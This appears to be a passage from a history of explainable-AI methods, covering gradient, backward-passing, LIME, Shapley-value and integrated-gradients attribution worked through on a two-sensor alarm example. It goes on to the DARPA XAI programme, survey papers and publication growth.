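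LRP in this basic form therefore does no better on the alarm. In the network version of the alarm, the hidden unit is *h* = max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the output is *y* = 1 − *h*. When both sensors are on, *h* is 0 and the whole output comes from the constant 1 in the formula for *y*. The hidden unit has no relevance to pass back, so both sensors get 0. Total relevance is conserved only if one counts the share assigned to the constant, which is not an input feature.

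### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT to handle cases like this one. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) introduced the method, and their 2017 paper gives it in fuller form. DeepLIFT also passes numbers backwards through the network, but the numbers are differences from a reference. The user chooses a reference input, the network processes it, and every unit's activation on it becomes that unit's reference value. If *t* is the output, *t*⁰ its reference value and Δ*t* = *t* − *t*⁰ the difference, the contributions *C*ᵢ of the features have to satisfy

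Σᵢ *C*ᵢ = Δ*t*.

The researchers call this property summation-to-delta. DeepLIFT calculates the contributions using a multiplier for each connection between units. The multiplier is the first unit's contribution to the second unit's difference from its reference value, divided by the first unit's own difference from reference. It resembles a derivative but covers the whole change from the reference value to the actual value. Multipliers also combine like derivatives, so a single backward pass can multiply them along each route through the network and add the products.

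The calculation for the alarm uses the reference (0, 0) and the quantity inside the hidden unit, *u* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂.

| Quantity | Reference value | Actual value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | +1 each |
| *u* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| *h* = max(0, *u*) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *y* = 1 − *h* | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The multiplier from each sensor to *u* is −1, the sensor's weight in the formula. The multiplier from *u* to *h* is (−1)/(−2) = ½, whereas the gradient would be 0. The multiplier from *h* to *y* is −1. Multiplying the three gives (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½, so each sensor contributes ½, and the two contributions add up to the rise in *y* from 0 to 1.

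The step from *u* to *h* uses what Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule, which can mislead. In their example, a network outputs the smaller of two numbers, so its output depends on both. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the reference is zero, the Rescale rule assigns the entire output of 2 to the second input and nothing to the first. They therefore added an alternative, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* names the reference and the choice between these rules as the two decisions that matter for a DeepLIFT user. Integrated gradients, a method from the same period that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, also handles flat regions.

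### LIME

All the backward-passing methods need access to a neural network's weights. Outsiders rarely have that access, and some models, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees), don't have such weights. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work with any model. Like Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, LIME fits a simple model to the complex one, but the simple model only has to be accurate near one input.

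LIME first divides the input into components that a person can recognize. These are words in a text, or "super-pixels" (connected patches of similar pixels) in an image. A list of ones and zeros, *z*′, records which components are present. The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw many random samples, each with some of the components switched off. In a text this deletes words, and in an image it greys out patches.
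2. Run the black box on each sample *z* and record its output *f*(*z*).
3. Give each sample a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original input *x* and σ is a width that the user sets. Samples that resemble the original count for more.
4. Fit a linear model *g* with at most *K* non-zero weights so that it minimizes Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

LIME's last step uses lasso, a form of regression that favours few features, to select *K* components, and then ordinary least squares to set their weights, which form the explanation. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

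To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained interpretable classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words on average. A competing method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The test measured only whether the explanations included the right words, not whether they weighted them correctly.

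The alarm has only four on/off cases, so sampling is unnecessary. With equal weights on all four, the best linear fit is *g* = 0.25 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Alarm | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

Each sensor gets an attribution of 0.5, because a linear model can assign only one weight to each sensor, and that weight is the average of the sensor's two effects, 1 when the other sensor is off and 0 when it is on. The surrogate is wrong in every case. For the input it is supposed to explain, it predicts 1.25, while the alarm outputs 1.

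Weighting the samples by distance lowers the attributions. For one particular width, LIME's formula gives weight 1 to the case with both sensors on, ¼ to each case with one sensor off, and 1/16 to the case with both off. The best fit is then 0.64 + 0.2*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂. It predicts 1.04 for the input (1, 1), which is closer to the alarm's actual output, but each sensor's attribution has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. As the width shrinks further, the surrogate becomes more accurate near the input and both attributions approach 0, the same result as removing one sensor at a time. Nothing in the alarm determines which width is correct.

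Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the result to the user. The choice of components also limits what LIME can explain. For example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot express why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Random sampling adds uncertainty because each run draws different samples. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

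### The husky-and-wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME helps people recognize a bad model. One experiment used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On a new collection of websites about religion, its accuracy was 57.3%, while a version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0%, although that version had scored lower on the original posts. Online workers without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of both classifiers and generally picked the better one, whether the explanations came from LIME or the one-word-at-a-time method, but they did so more often with LIME.

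In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted patches of snow for the misclassified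 husky, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the flawed model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large change in the second row is good evidence that the explanations directed people to the flaw. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. All participants answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change could have come from thinking longer. Nobody saw a sound classifier, so it is unclear whether the students learned to tell good models from bad ones or became more suspicious in general. Snow is also an easy flaw for LIME to reveal, because it occupies a patch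 of the image that the method can highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

### How the families compare

Gradients, one-at-a-time removal and basic LRP all assign the alarm's sensors 0 and 0, while DeepLIFT assigns them ½ and ½. A LIME-style fit can give anything in between, depending on its width. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements of this kind to choices built into the methods, such as the reference, the range of altered inputs and the rule for passing relevance backwards. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to report these choices along with their results. SHAP's developers later presented several of these methods as versions of a single one, but in practice the families require different things from the user.

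| Family | Access to the model | Cost of one explanation | Interactions between features | Choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: saliency maps, Grad-CAM | Derivatives of the output, and for Grad-CAM the feature maps of a layer | One forward and one backward pass | Covers only small changes at the input and gives 0 where the output is flat | Which output to explain; for Grad-CAM, which layer |
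| Backward-passing: LRP, DeepLIFT | All weights and activations | About the same as a gradient; DeepLIFT also runs the reference input | Divides joint effects by a fixed rule, which may credit only one of the features involved | The propagation rule; for DeepLIFT, the reference |
| Perturbation: one-at-a-time removal, occlusion | Inputs and outputs only | At least one run of the model per feature or patch position | Gives too little credit to features that can replace each other and too much to features that need each other | The replacement value; for occlusion, the size and step of the patch |
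| Surrogate: LIME | Inputs and outputs only | Often thousands of runs of the model, plus a regression | Averages a feature's varying effects into one weight | The components, the number of samples, the distance and its width, and the number of features shown |

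## How the Shapley value entered machine learning, 2001 to 2017

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in his 1953 doctoral dissertation, decades before researchers used it to explain models. His paper *A value for n-person games* starts from the problem that a person who may have to play a game needs to know what playing is worth to her. For many games, cooperative game theory did not determine this. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

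### Dividing a joint payoff

Suppose *n* players can earn money together. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the value function *v* gives the amount *v*(*S*) that the members of coalition *S* could earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing. If everyone cooperates, they earn *v*(*N*), where *N* is the set of all players, and have to divide it among themselves.

Shapley's solution can be pictured with players joining a coalition one at a time, each getting the amount by which her arrival raises the coalition's worth. Since this amount usually depends on who is already there, the solution averages it over all possible orders of arrival.

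In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) describes a parliament with 100 seats, in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth, which happens in a third of the possible orders of arrival, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The five small parties split the remaining 2/3 equally, at 2/15 each.

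There are *n*! orders, but many of them put the same players ahead of player *i*. Grouping these orders together gives the usual formula:

φᵢ(*v*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* that do not include *i*. The second bracket is *i*'s marginal contribution, the amount that *i* adds to *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, since they can arrive in |*S*|! different orders and the players after *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders.

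In the two-sensor alarm, the sensors are the players, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the sensors in *S* are on and the others are at their baseline of 0. The alarm rings if at least one sensor is on, so every coalition except the empty one has a value of 1.

| Order | Added by sensor 1 | Added by sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1, then sensor 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 2, then sensor 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

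The shares add up to 1, the rise in the output. Removing one sensor at a time measures what each adds when it comes last, which is 0, and switching on one sensor from the baseline measures what it adds when it comes first, which is 1. The Shapley value is the average of these two amounts.

Each sensor also gets a Shapley value of ½ if the alarm rings only when both sensors are on. The sensor that comes second adds the full 1, and each comes second in half the orders. A technician therefore cannot tell from the Shapley values whether one broken sensor would silence the alarm.

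### Why the axioms leave one solution

Shapley did not simply propose averaging over orders. He listed properties that a solution should have and proved that only one solution has them all. In Serrano's version there are four such axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to *v*(*N*).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
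- **Additivity:** if two games are combined by adding their value functions, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

Shapley's original list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has three axioms because one covers both efficiency and null players.

The proof of uniqueness breaks a game into simple pieces. In the primitive game of a group of players *R*, a coalition is worth 1 if it includes all of *R* and 0 otherwise. If this game is multiplied by a number *c*, players outside *R* still add nothing, so they get nothing. The members of *R* are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and these shares must add up to *c*. Each member therefore gets *c*/|*R*|. Every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such multiples, so additivity fixes every player's share.

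The alarm game is the primitive game of sensor 1, plus that of sensor 2, minus that of the pair. Without the subtraction, the pair would have a worth of 2 instead of 1. Sensor 1 gets 1 from its own game and −½ from the pair's, for a total of ½.

This proof relies heavily on additivity, but Serrano considers it the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. Additivity also appears to require deciding how payoffs should be divided in all games, even if one only wants to divide a single payoff. Neyman (1989) reduced this requirement in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* by showing that the axioms need only apply to the game in question, its subgames (the same game played by some of the players), and sums and differences of these.

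The Shapley value can also be characterized without additivity. In the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that her marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. He proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient solution with this property, and published the result in 1985.

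The null-player axiom follows from Young's conditions. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency imply that every player receives 0. A player who adds nothing to any coalition in another game has the same marginal contributions as in the first, so by monotonicity she also receives 0.

Monotonicity is easier to justify for models than additivity. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a forerunner of SHAP, restates monotonicity as a comparison between two models. If adding a feature always raises the first model's output by at least as much as the second's, the feature's attribution must be at least as large for the first model. Without this property, engineers could make a bank's model depend more on income in every situation and still see income's attribution fall.

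### Sharing out explained variance

In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), Lipovetsky and Conklin applied the Shapley value to regression to deal with correlated predictors, which make even a linear model hard to interpret. If income and savings rise and fall together, a regression can give most of the weight to either one with little effect on its predictions, so the coefficients are a poor guide to importance.

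Their players were the predictors, and the payoff was the explained variance, the proportion of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. Suppose income alone explains 40% of the variation in repayments, savings alone explain 30%, and the two together explain 50%. If income comes first, it gets 40 points and savings add 10. If savings come first, they get 30 and income adds 20. The averages, 30 for income and 20 for savings, add up to 50 and give each predictor part of the credit for the information they share.

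As Lundberg and Lee point out, this method requires a new regression for every subset of the predictors. With 20 predictors there are more than a million subsets. The result is a global explanation, because explained variance measures how well the model fits the whole dataset.

According to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value in 2004 to identify which parts of biological and artificial networks perform a function, and Cohen and colleagues adapted that work in 2007 to select features for a model.

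### Explaining single predictions

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing Shapley values as a measure of importance for individual predictions. They wanted one method for every type of classifier, so that users would not have to learn a new kind of explanation when they replaced a model.

Removing one feature at a time fails on expressions such as (1 OR 1), so in 2009 they proposed retraining the classifier on every subset of the features. Their 2010 paper kept the subsets but avoided the retraining. For each subset, or coalition, *S*, it fixes the features in *S* at their actual values and averages the prediction over all possible values of the others. The worth of *S* is this average minus the average prediction over all possible inputs.

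For (1 OR 1), three of the four possible inputs produce 1, so the average prediction is ¾. Knowing either value raises the prediction to 1, a gain of ¼, and knowing the other as well adds nothing, so each value gets ⅛. The alarm's sensors got ½ each because the baseline there was a silent alarm. Here the baseline is the average over all four inputs, which leaves a smaller difference to divide.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko arrived at the Shapley formula by thinking about interactions between features. They assigned a contribution to every group of features and divided it equally among the group's members. In the example, each value contributes ¼ alone, and the pair contributes −¼ because the two values overlap. Each value therefore receives ¼ plus half of −¼, or ⅛. They proved that this equal division always produces the Shapley value. The group contributions are the multiples of primitive games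 in the game-theoretic proof that the Shapley value is unique.

In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over the possible values of a feature as if all were equally likely. They did this to avoid assumptions about which values matter, but if income is a feature, for example, a rare income gets as much weight as a common one.

Going through every coalition quickly becomes impractical, so they estimated the Shapley values by sampling, using the definition based on orders and an algorithm that Castro and colleagues had published in 2008. To estimate a feature's value, the method draws a random order, gives random values to the features that come after it, and runs the model with and without it. The average difference over many draws approaches the Shapley value. The user can stop when the estimate is precise enough and doesn't have to retrain the model.

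Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, present a version that works for any classification or regression model. They note that for additive models, such as the made-up bank score, it agrees with the explanations already commonly used. In an additive model, a feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so averaging over the orders gives that same amount.

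Datta, Sen and Zick reached the same formula through research on computer security. They presented *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) at an IEEE symposium on security and privacy as a way to audit automated decisions. Auditors often need to measure the influence of inputs that act together, such as income and age in a loan decision. The Shapley value gives each input its average contribution across all combinations of inputs.

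### Integrated gradients

Shapley values are harder to compute for images, because every pixel is a feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that also comes from the economics of cost sharing. They relied on axioms to judge attribution methods because none of the experiments they considered could separate faults in the method from faults in the model or the altered data. If altering the highest-scoring pixels lowers a network's output, for instance, the explanation may have found the important pixels, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural image.

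"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) treats two axioms as fundamental. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients can violate this axiom because the gradient is zero where the output is flat around the input. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently.

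DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks, which for non-negative inputs amount to

- network A: max(0, *x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂)
- network B: max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − *x*₂).

The two networks always give the same output, but network B subtracts the 1 in a separate unit. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1). The table gives the attributions to *x*₁ and *x*₂, with DeepLIFT using its Rescale rule.

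| Network | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| B | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer studying a network's internals may want to see such a difference, but an applicant affected only by the output has no reason to.

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline *b* to the input *x* and computes the gradient at every point on the way. The attribution of feature *i* is its average gradient along this path multiplied by the distance it has moved:

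IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to Shapley's efficiency axiom. In practice, software adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. The researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions to within 5% of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), and they advise users to check how close it is.

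For the alarm, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and both sensors have the same value, α, at each point. The output min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) is therefore 2α up to the midpoint and 1 after it. The gradient for each sensor is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each sensor gets the average, ½, instead of the plain gradient's 0.

This result depends on how the alarm behaves between its on and off states. The function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) matches the alarm in all four on/off cases, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that integrated gradients is undefined for it on this path because its derivatives do not exist there. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂³ − *x*₁*x*₂³ also matches the alarm in all four cases, but integrated gradients gives the sensors ¾ and ¼. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ for all three functions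 because they use only those four cases. If a sensor can only report 0 or 1, it is hard to see why the values in between should affect the explanation.

### The link to Aumann and Shapley

*Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of them individually significant. Economists later used the resulting formula to divide the cost of a project among participants who demand different amounts of it. Integrated gradients is the same formula, with a model in place of the cost function and features in place of the participants' demands.

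The connection becomes clearer if one divides each feature's change from baseline to input into a thousand small steps and treats every step as a player. A random order mixes the steps of different features, so at any moment each feature has completed about the same proportion of its change. The path from baseline to input is therefore close to the straight line used in integrated gradients.

The ordinary Shapley value changes one whole feature at a time. For the alarm, it averages over two paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1), one through (1, 0) and the other through (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues show that the choice of path can greatly affect the result. For example, suppose *f* is the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The first number is smaller all along the straight line between them, so that path gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives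 each number ½, because changing either one alone would leave the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

They nonetheless argued that integrated gradients had a special status, claiming that path-based methods are the only ones that satisfy a set of axioms including completeness and linearity (a stronger form of additivity), and that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later researchers found counterexamples to both claims. The corrected version of the first claim, for smooth functions, requires one more axiom, that no attribution may be negative if moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output. Even then, any average over paths on which no feature turns back satisfies the axioms, and the Shapley value is one such average.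 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain other sets of axioms, so the choice between the two methods depends on which axioms one accepts.

The practical case for integrated gradients is stronger. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, and switching them from baseline to original one at a time, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that images mixing original and baseline pixels would be unlike anything in the training data and would distort the attributions. The straight-line path used by integrated gradients avoids these mixtures, but with a black baseline it passes through very dark versions of the image, which may also be unlike the training data.

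In one application, they used the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. A heat map of the attributions led them to this fault, but one example is little evidence of how often the method would miss such faults.

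### From dividing money to explaining predictions

Shapley's theorem applies mathematically to a prediction as well as to a business partnership, but the reasons for accepting its axioms were about people. *A value for n-person games* assumes that players cooperate and can transfer what they earn to each other. Dividing the money can be unfair to business partners because they have claims on it, but an input to a prediction, such as a credit enquiry, has no claims and cannot be treated unfairly.

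Players can also refuse to cooperate. In the alarm game, each sensor can produce the full payoff of 1 alone but gets only ½. Two people in this position would work separately and earn 1 each. Young excludes such games in his working paper by assuming that separate groups never lose by joining forces, although the theorem as Serrano states it has no such restriction. The assumption fails for models whenever two features carry the same information. The shares are still Shapley values, but one can no longer defend them as a split that reasonable partners would accept.

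The axioms therefore need a different justification. Štrumbelj and Kononenko offer one for the first three: efficiency makes contributions comparable between predictions and between models, symmetry gives features with identical influence equal contributions, and the null-player axiom gives 0 to a feature without influence. These are sensible requirements for a measure. Efficiency is the most debatable, because partners have to divide all the money they earned, whereas an explanation could report a joint effect without dividing it.

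The larger difference is in the value function. For a partnership, it describes what each group could earn, which is a fact about the business even if it is hard to find out. For a trained model, someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Lipovetsky and Conklin fitted a new model without the feature, Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over its possible values, and Sundararajan and colleagues replaced its value with a baseline.

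Each choice has consequences that the axioms do not rule out. For example, with a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly 0, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. If a network recognizes a panda partly by the black patches around its eyes, the explanation will leave those patches out. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys "a complete absence of signal", but a black image does not meet that condition when the network uses black areas to recognize the panda.

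For tabular data, the main alternatives are a marginal value function, which fills in absent features from the data regardless of the present ones, and a conditional value function, which fills in values that are likely given the present ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only if the features are independent, unlike a bank applicant's income and savings. The choice between them became a central dispute after SHAP made Shapley values popular.

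## How explainable AI became a research field, 2015 to 2021

By the middle of 2016, researchers had published saliency maps, LRP, LIME and several Shapley-based methods, but the subject had no settled name. Jacovi (2023) notes in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* that the current labels for such work are much more recent than the work itself. A US military research programme made the name "explainable AI" widely known, and by 2021 the subject had its own workshops, standard reviews and thousands of papers.

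### Why demand rose around 2016

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the problem of explaining AI systems as partly a result of AI's progress. Early systems could print a trace of their reasoning, as MYCIN did, but they were expensive to build and failed in situations their designers had not foreseen. Deep neural networks and other learned models worked much better but left no such trace.

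The use of opaque scores to judge people also created demand for explanations. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. It argued that the software was biased against black defendants, who could not check their scores because the vendor kept the formula secret. Credit applicants also complained that they could not inspect their scores. The European Union adopted a new data protection law the same year, and some lawyers interpreted it as including a right to explanation.

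Public funding followed through a DARPA programme managed by David Gunning. In a November 2017 update on the programme, Gunning listed finance, law, transport, security, medicine and the military among the fields that needed explanations.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. The programme was intended to help end users who have to act on a system's output. The call for proposals gives the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended some activity for further investigation. Gunning and Aha say in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to reflect its interest in the psychology of explanation.

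The programme had three technical areas. In the first, 11 teams built explainable models and interfaces for presenting the explanations. In the second, a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition reviewed psychological theories of explanation and developed ways to measure whether an explanation had worked. The third was evaluation, which DARPA gave to the Naval Research Laboratory. Clancey, a veteran of the expert-system era, also joined the work and describes it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

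DARPA suggested that the 11 teams modify deep networks to learn more explainable features, train interpretable models, or infer an approximate model from a black box's inputs and outputs. Its call cited LIME for the last approach. The Raytheon BBN team matched individual neurons to concepts, so that its system could call an object a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars". Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts to build a causal model of how they affected a network.

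All of this rested on the premise that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph that has neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other, but they call it "notional", and it plots no measurements. Craven and Shavlik's exchange-rate tree is an early counterexample, since it predicted as well as the network it imitated. Rudin later disputed the premise.

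The teams worked on two problem areas. "Data analytics" meant finding events of interest in images, video and text, and "autonomy" meant explaining the behaviour of simulated vehicles, drones and players of video games. Gunning and Aha's summary includes no test problems about loan decisions or criminal risk scores, although public concern about criminal risk scores had helped create the demand for explainable AI.

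The evaluation plan was more demanding than most earlier work. In the first phase, each team chose a test problem and had people perform a task under four conditions:

- with the new system and its explanations
- with the new system but no explanations
- with the new system and partial explanations
- with a standard system that offered no explanations.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues' husky study could not do. Comparing the second and fourth shows whether the new model itself performs better or worse than the standard one. The teams were to measure how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they performed the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

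Under the call for proposals, all developers were to work in a second phase on common problems defined by the government's evaluator. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described these problems as selected by the developers and the evaluator. If teams were tested on different problems, the results would be a poor basis for ranking their methods.

### What the programme found

Matt Turek, who later managed the programme, wrote its 2021 retrospective with Gunning and two colleagues. His slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarize the user studies, which had about 12,700 participants. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900.

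Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because people can like an explanation that does not help them. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was difficult enough for them to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting them could also make users perform worse. The slides give no effect sizes, and they cite a May 2019 report on the first phase, so they do not show how well these effects held up in the later evaluations.

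In one of the programme's projects, a team at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a system that detects a collapsed lung in medical images and explains its answer with well-chosen examples from its training data. In a user study, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had therefore learned something about the algorithm's behaviour, which was one of the programme's goals, but the result does not show that they made better diagnoses.

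Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. Berkeley researchers used a technique called guided zoom to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This use of explanation methods helps the developer improve the model, but it does not require the end user to understand anything.

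Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) list the Charles River team's main lessons, the first of which is that explanations have to be highly tailored to their scenario. This is awkward for a programme whose final product, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, was to be a library of software modules for building future systems. A module can compute a heat map for any image classifier, but someone still has to find out whether a heat map meets the needs of an analyst or a drone operator.

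### Conferences and reviews

While the programme was running, researchers organized workshops on explainable AI at the main machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, at the general AI conference IJCAI, and at conferences on human-computer interaction. Gunning and Aha mention all of these. Researchers working on discrimination and accountability had a separate series of workshops, which began in 2014 and became a conference in 2018. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists all publish at this conference, first called FAT* and now FAccT. The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence was first held in Lisbon in July 2023.

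Review articles gave the field a common way to sort its methods. In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) classified them by whether the model is interpretable or needs a post hoc explanation, whether the explanation is local or global, and whether the method works for every type of model. In *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti and colleagues (2018) sorted them by which of four problems they solve: imitating a whole black box with a readable model, as TREPAN does; explaining a single output, as LIME does; inspecting a property of the model, such as its sensitivity to one feature; and building an interpretable model from the start. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) defined explainability relative to an audience and linked it to "responsible AI", a broader agenda that includes fairness and privacy.

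These reviews are among the field's most cited works. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) report 8,402 citations for Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 5,507 for Adadi and Berrada, and 4,500 for Guidotti and colleagues in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, for "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" and "explainability" in titles, abstracts and keywords. The ten most cited works they found do not include the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, probably because it does not use those terms. In Jacovi's collection, the SHAP paper is the second most cited computer science paper among computer scientists working on explainable AI, after the LIME paper.

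### Publication counts

Shrinivasa and colleagues found that there were very few publications before 2018, and that the number grew from 2019, rose steeply after 2020 and peaked in 2023 and 2024. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives yearly figures for the keyword "explainable artificial intelligence", counted on 8 May 2025.

| Year | Publications | Increase on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | |
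| 2023 | 1,274 | 36% |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 54% |

A larger study of 13,961 records from the Web of Science, which Shrinivasa and colleagues summarize, found similar growth of about 62% by 2024.

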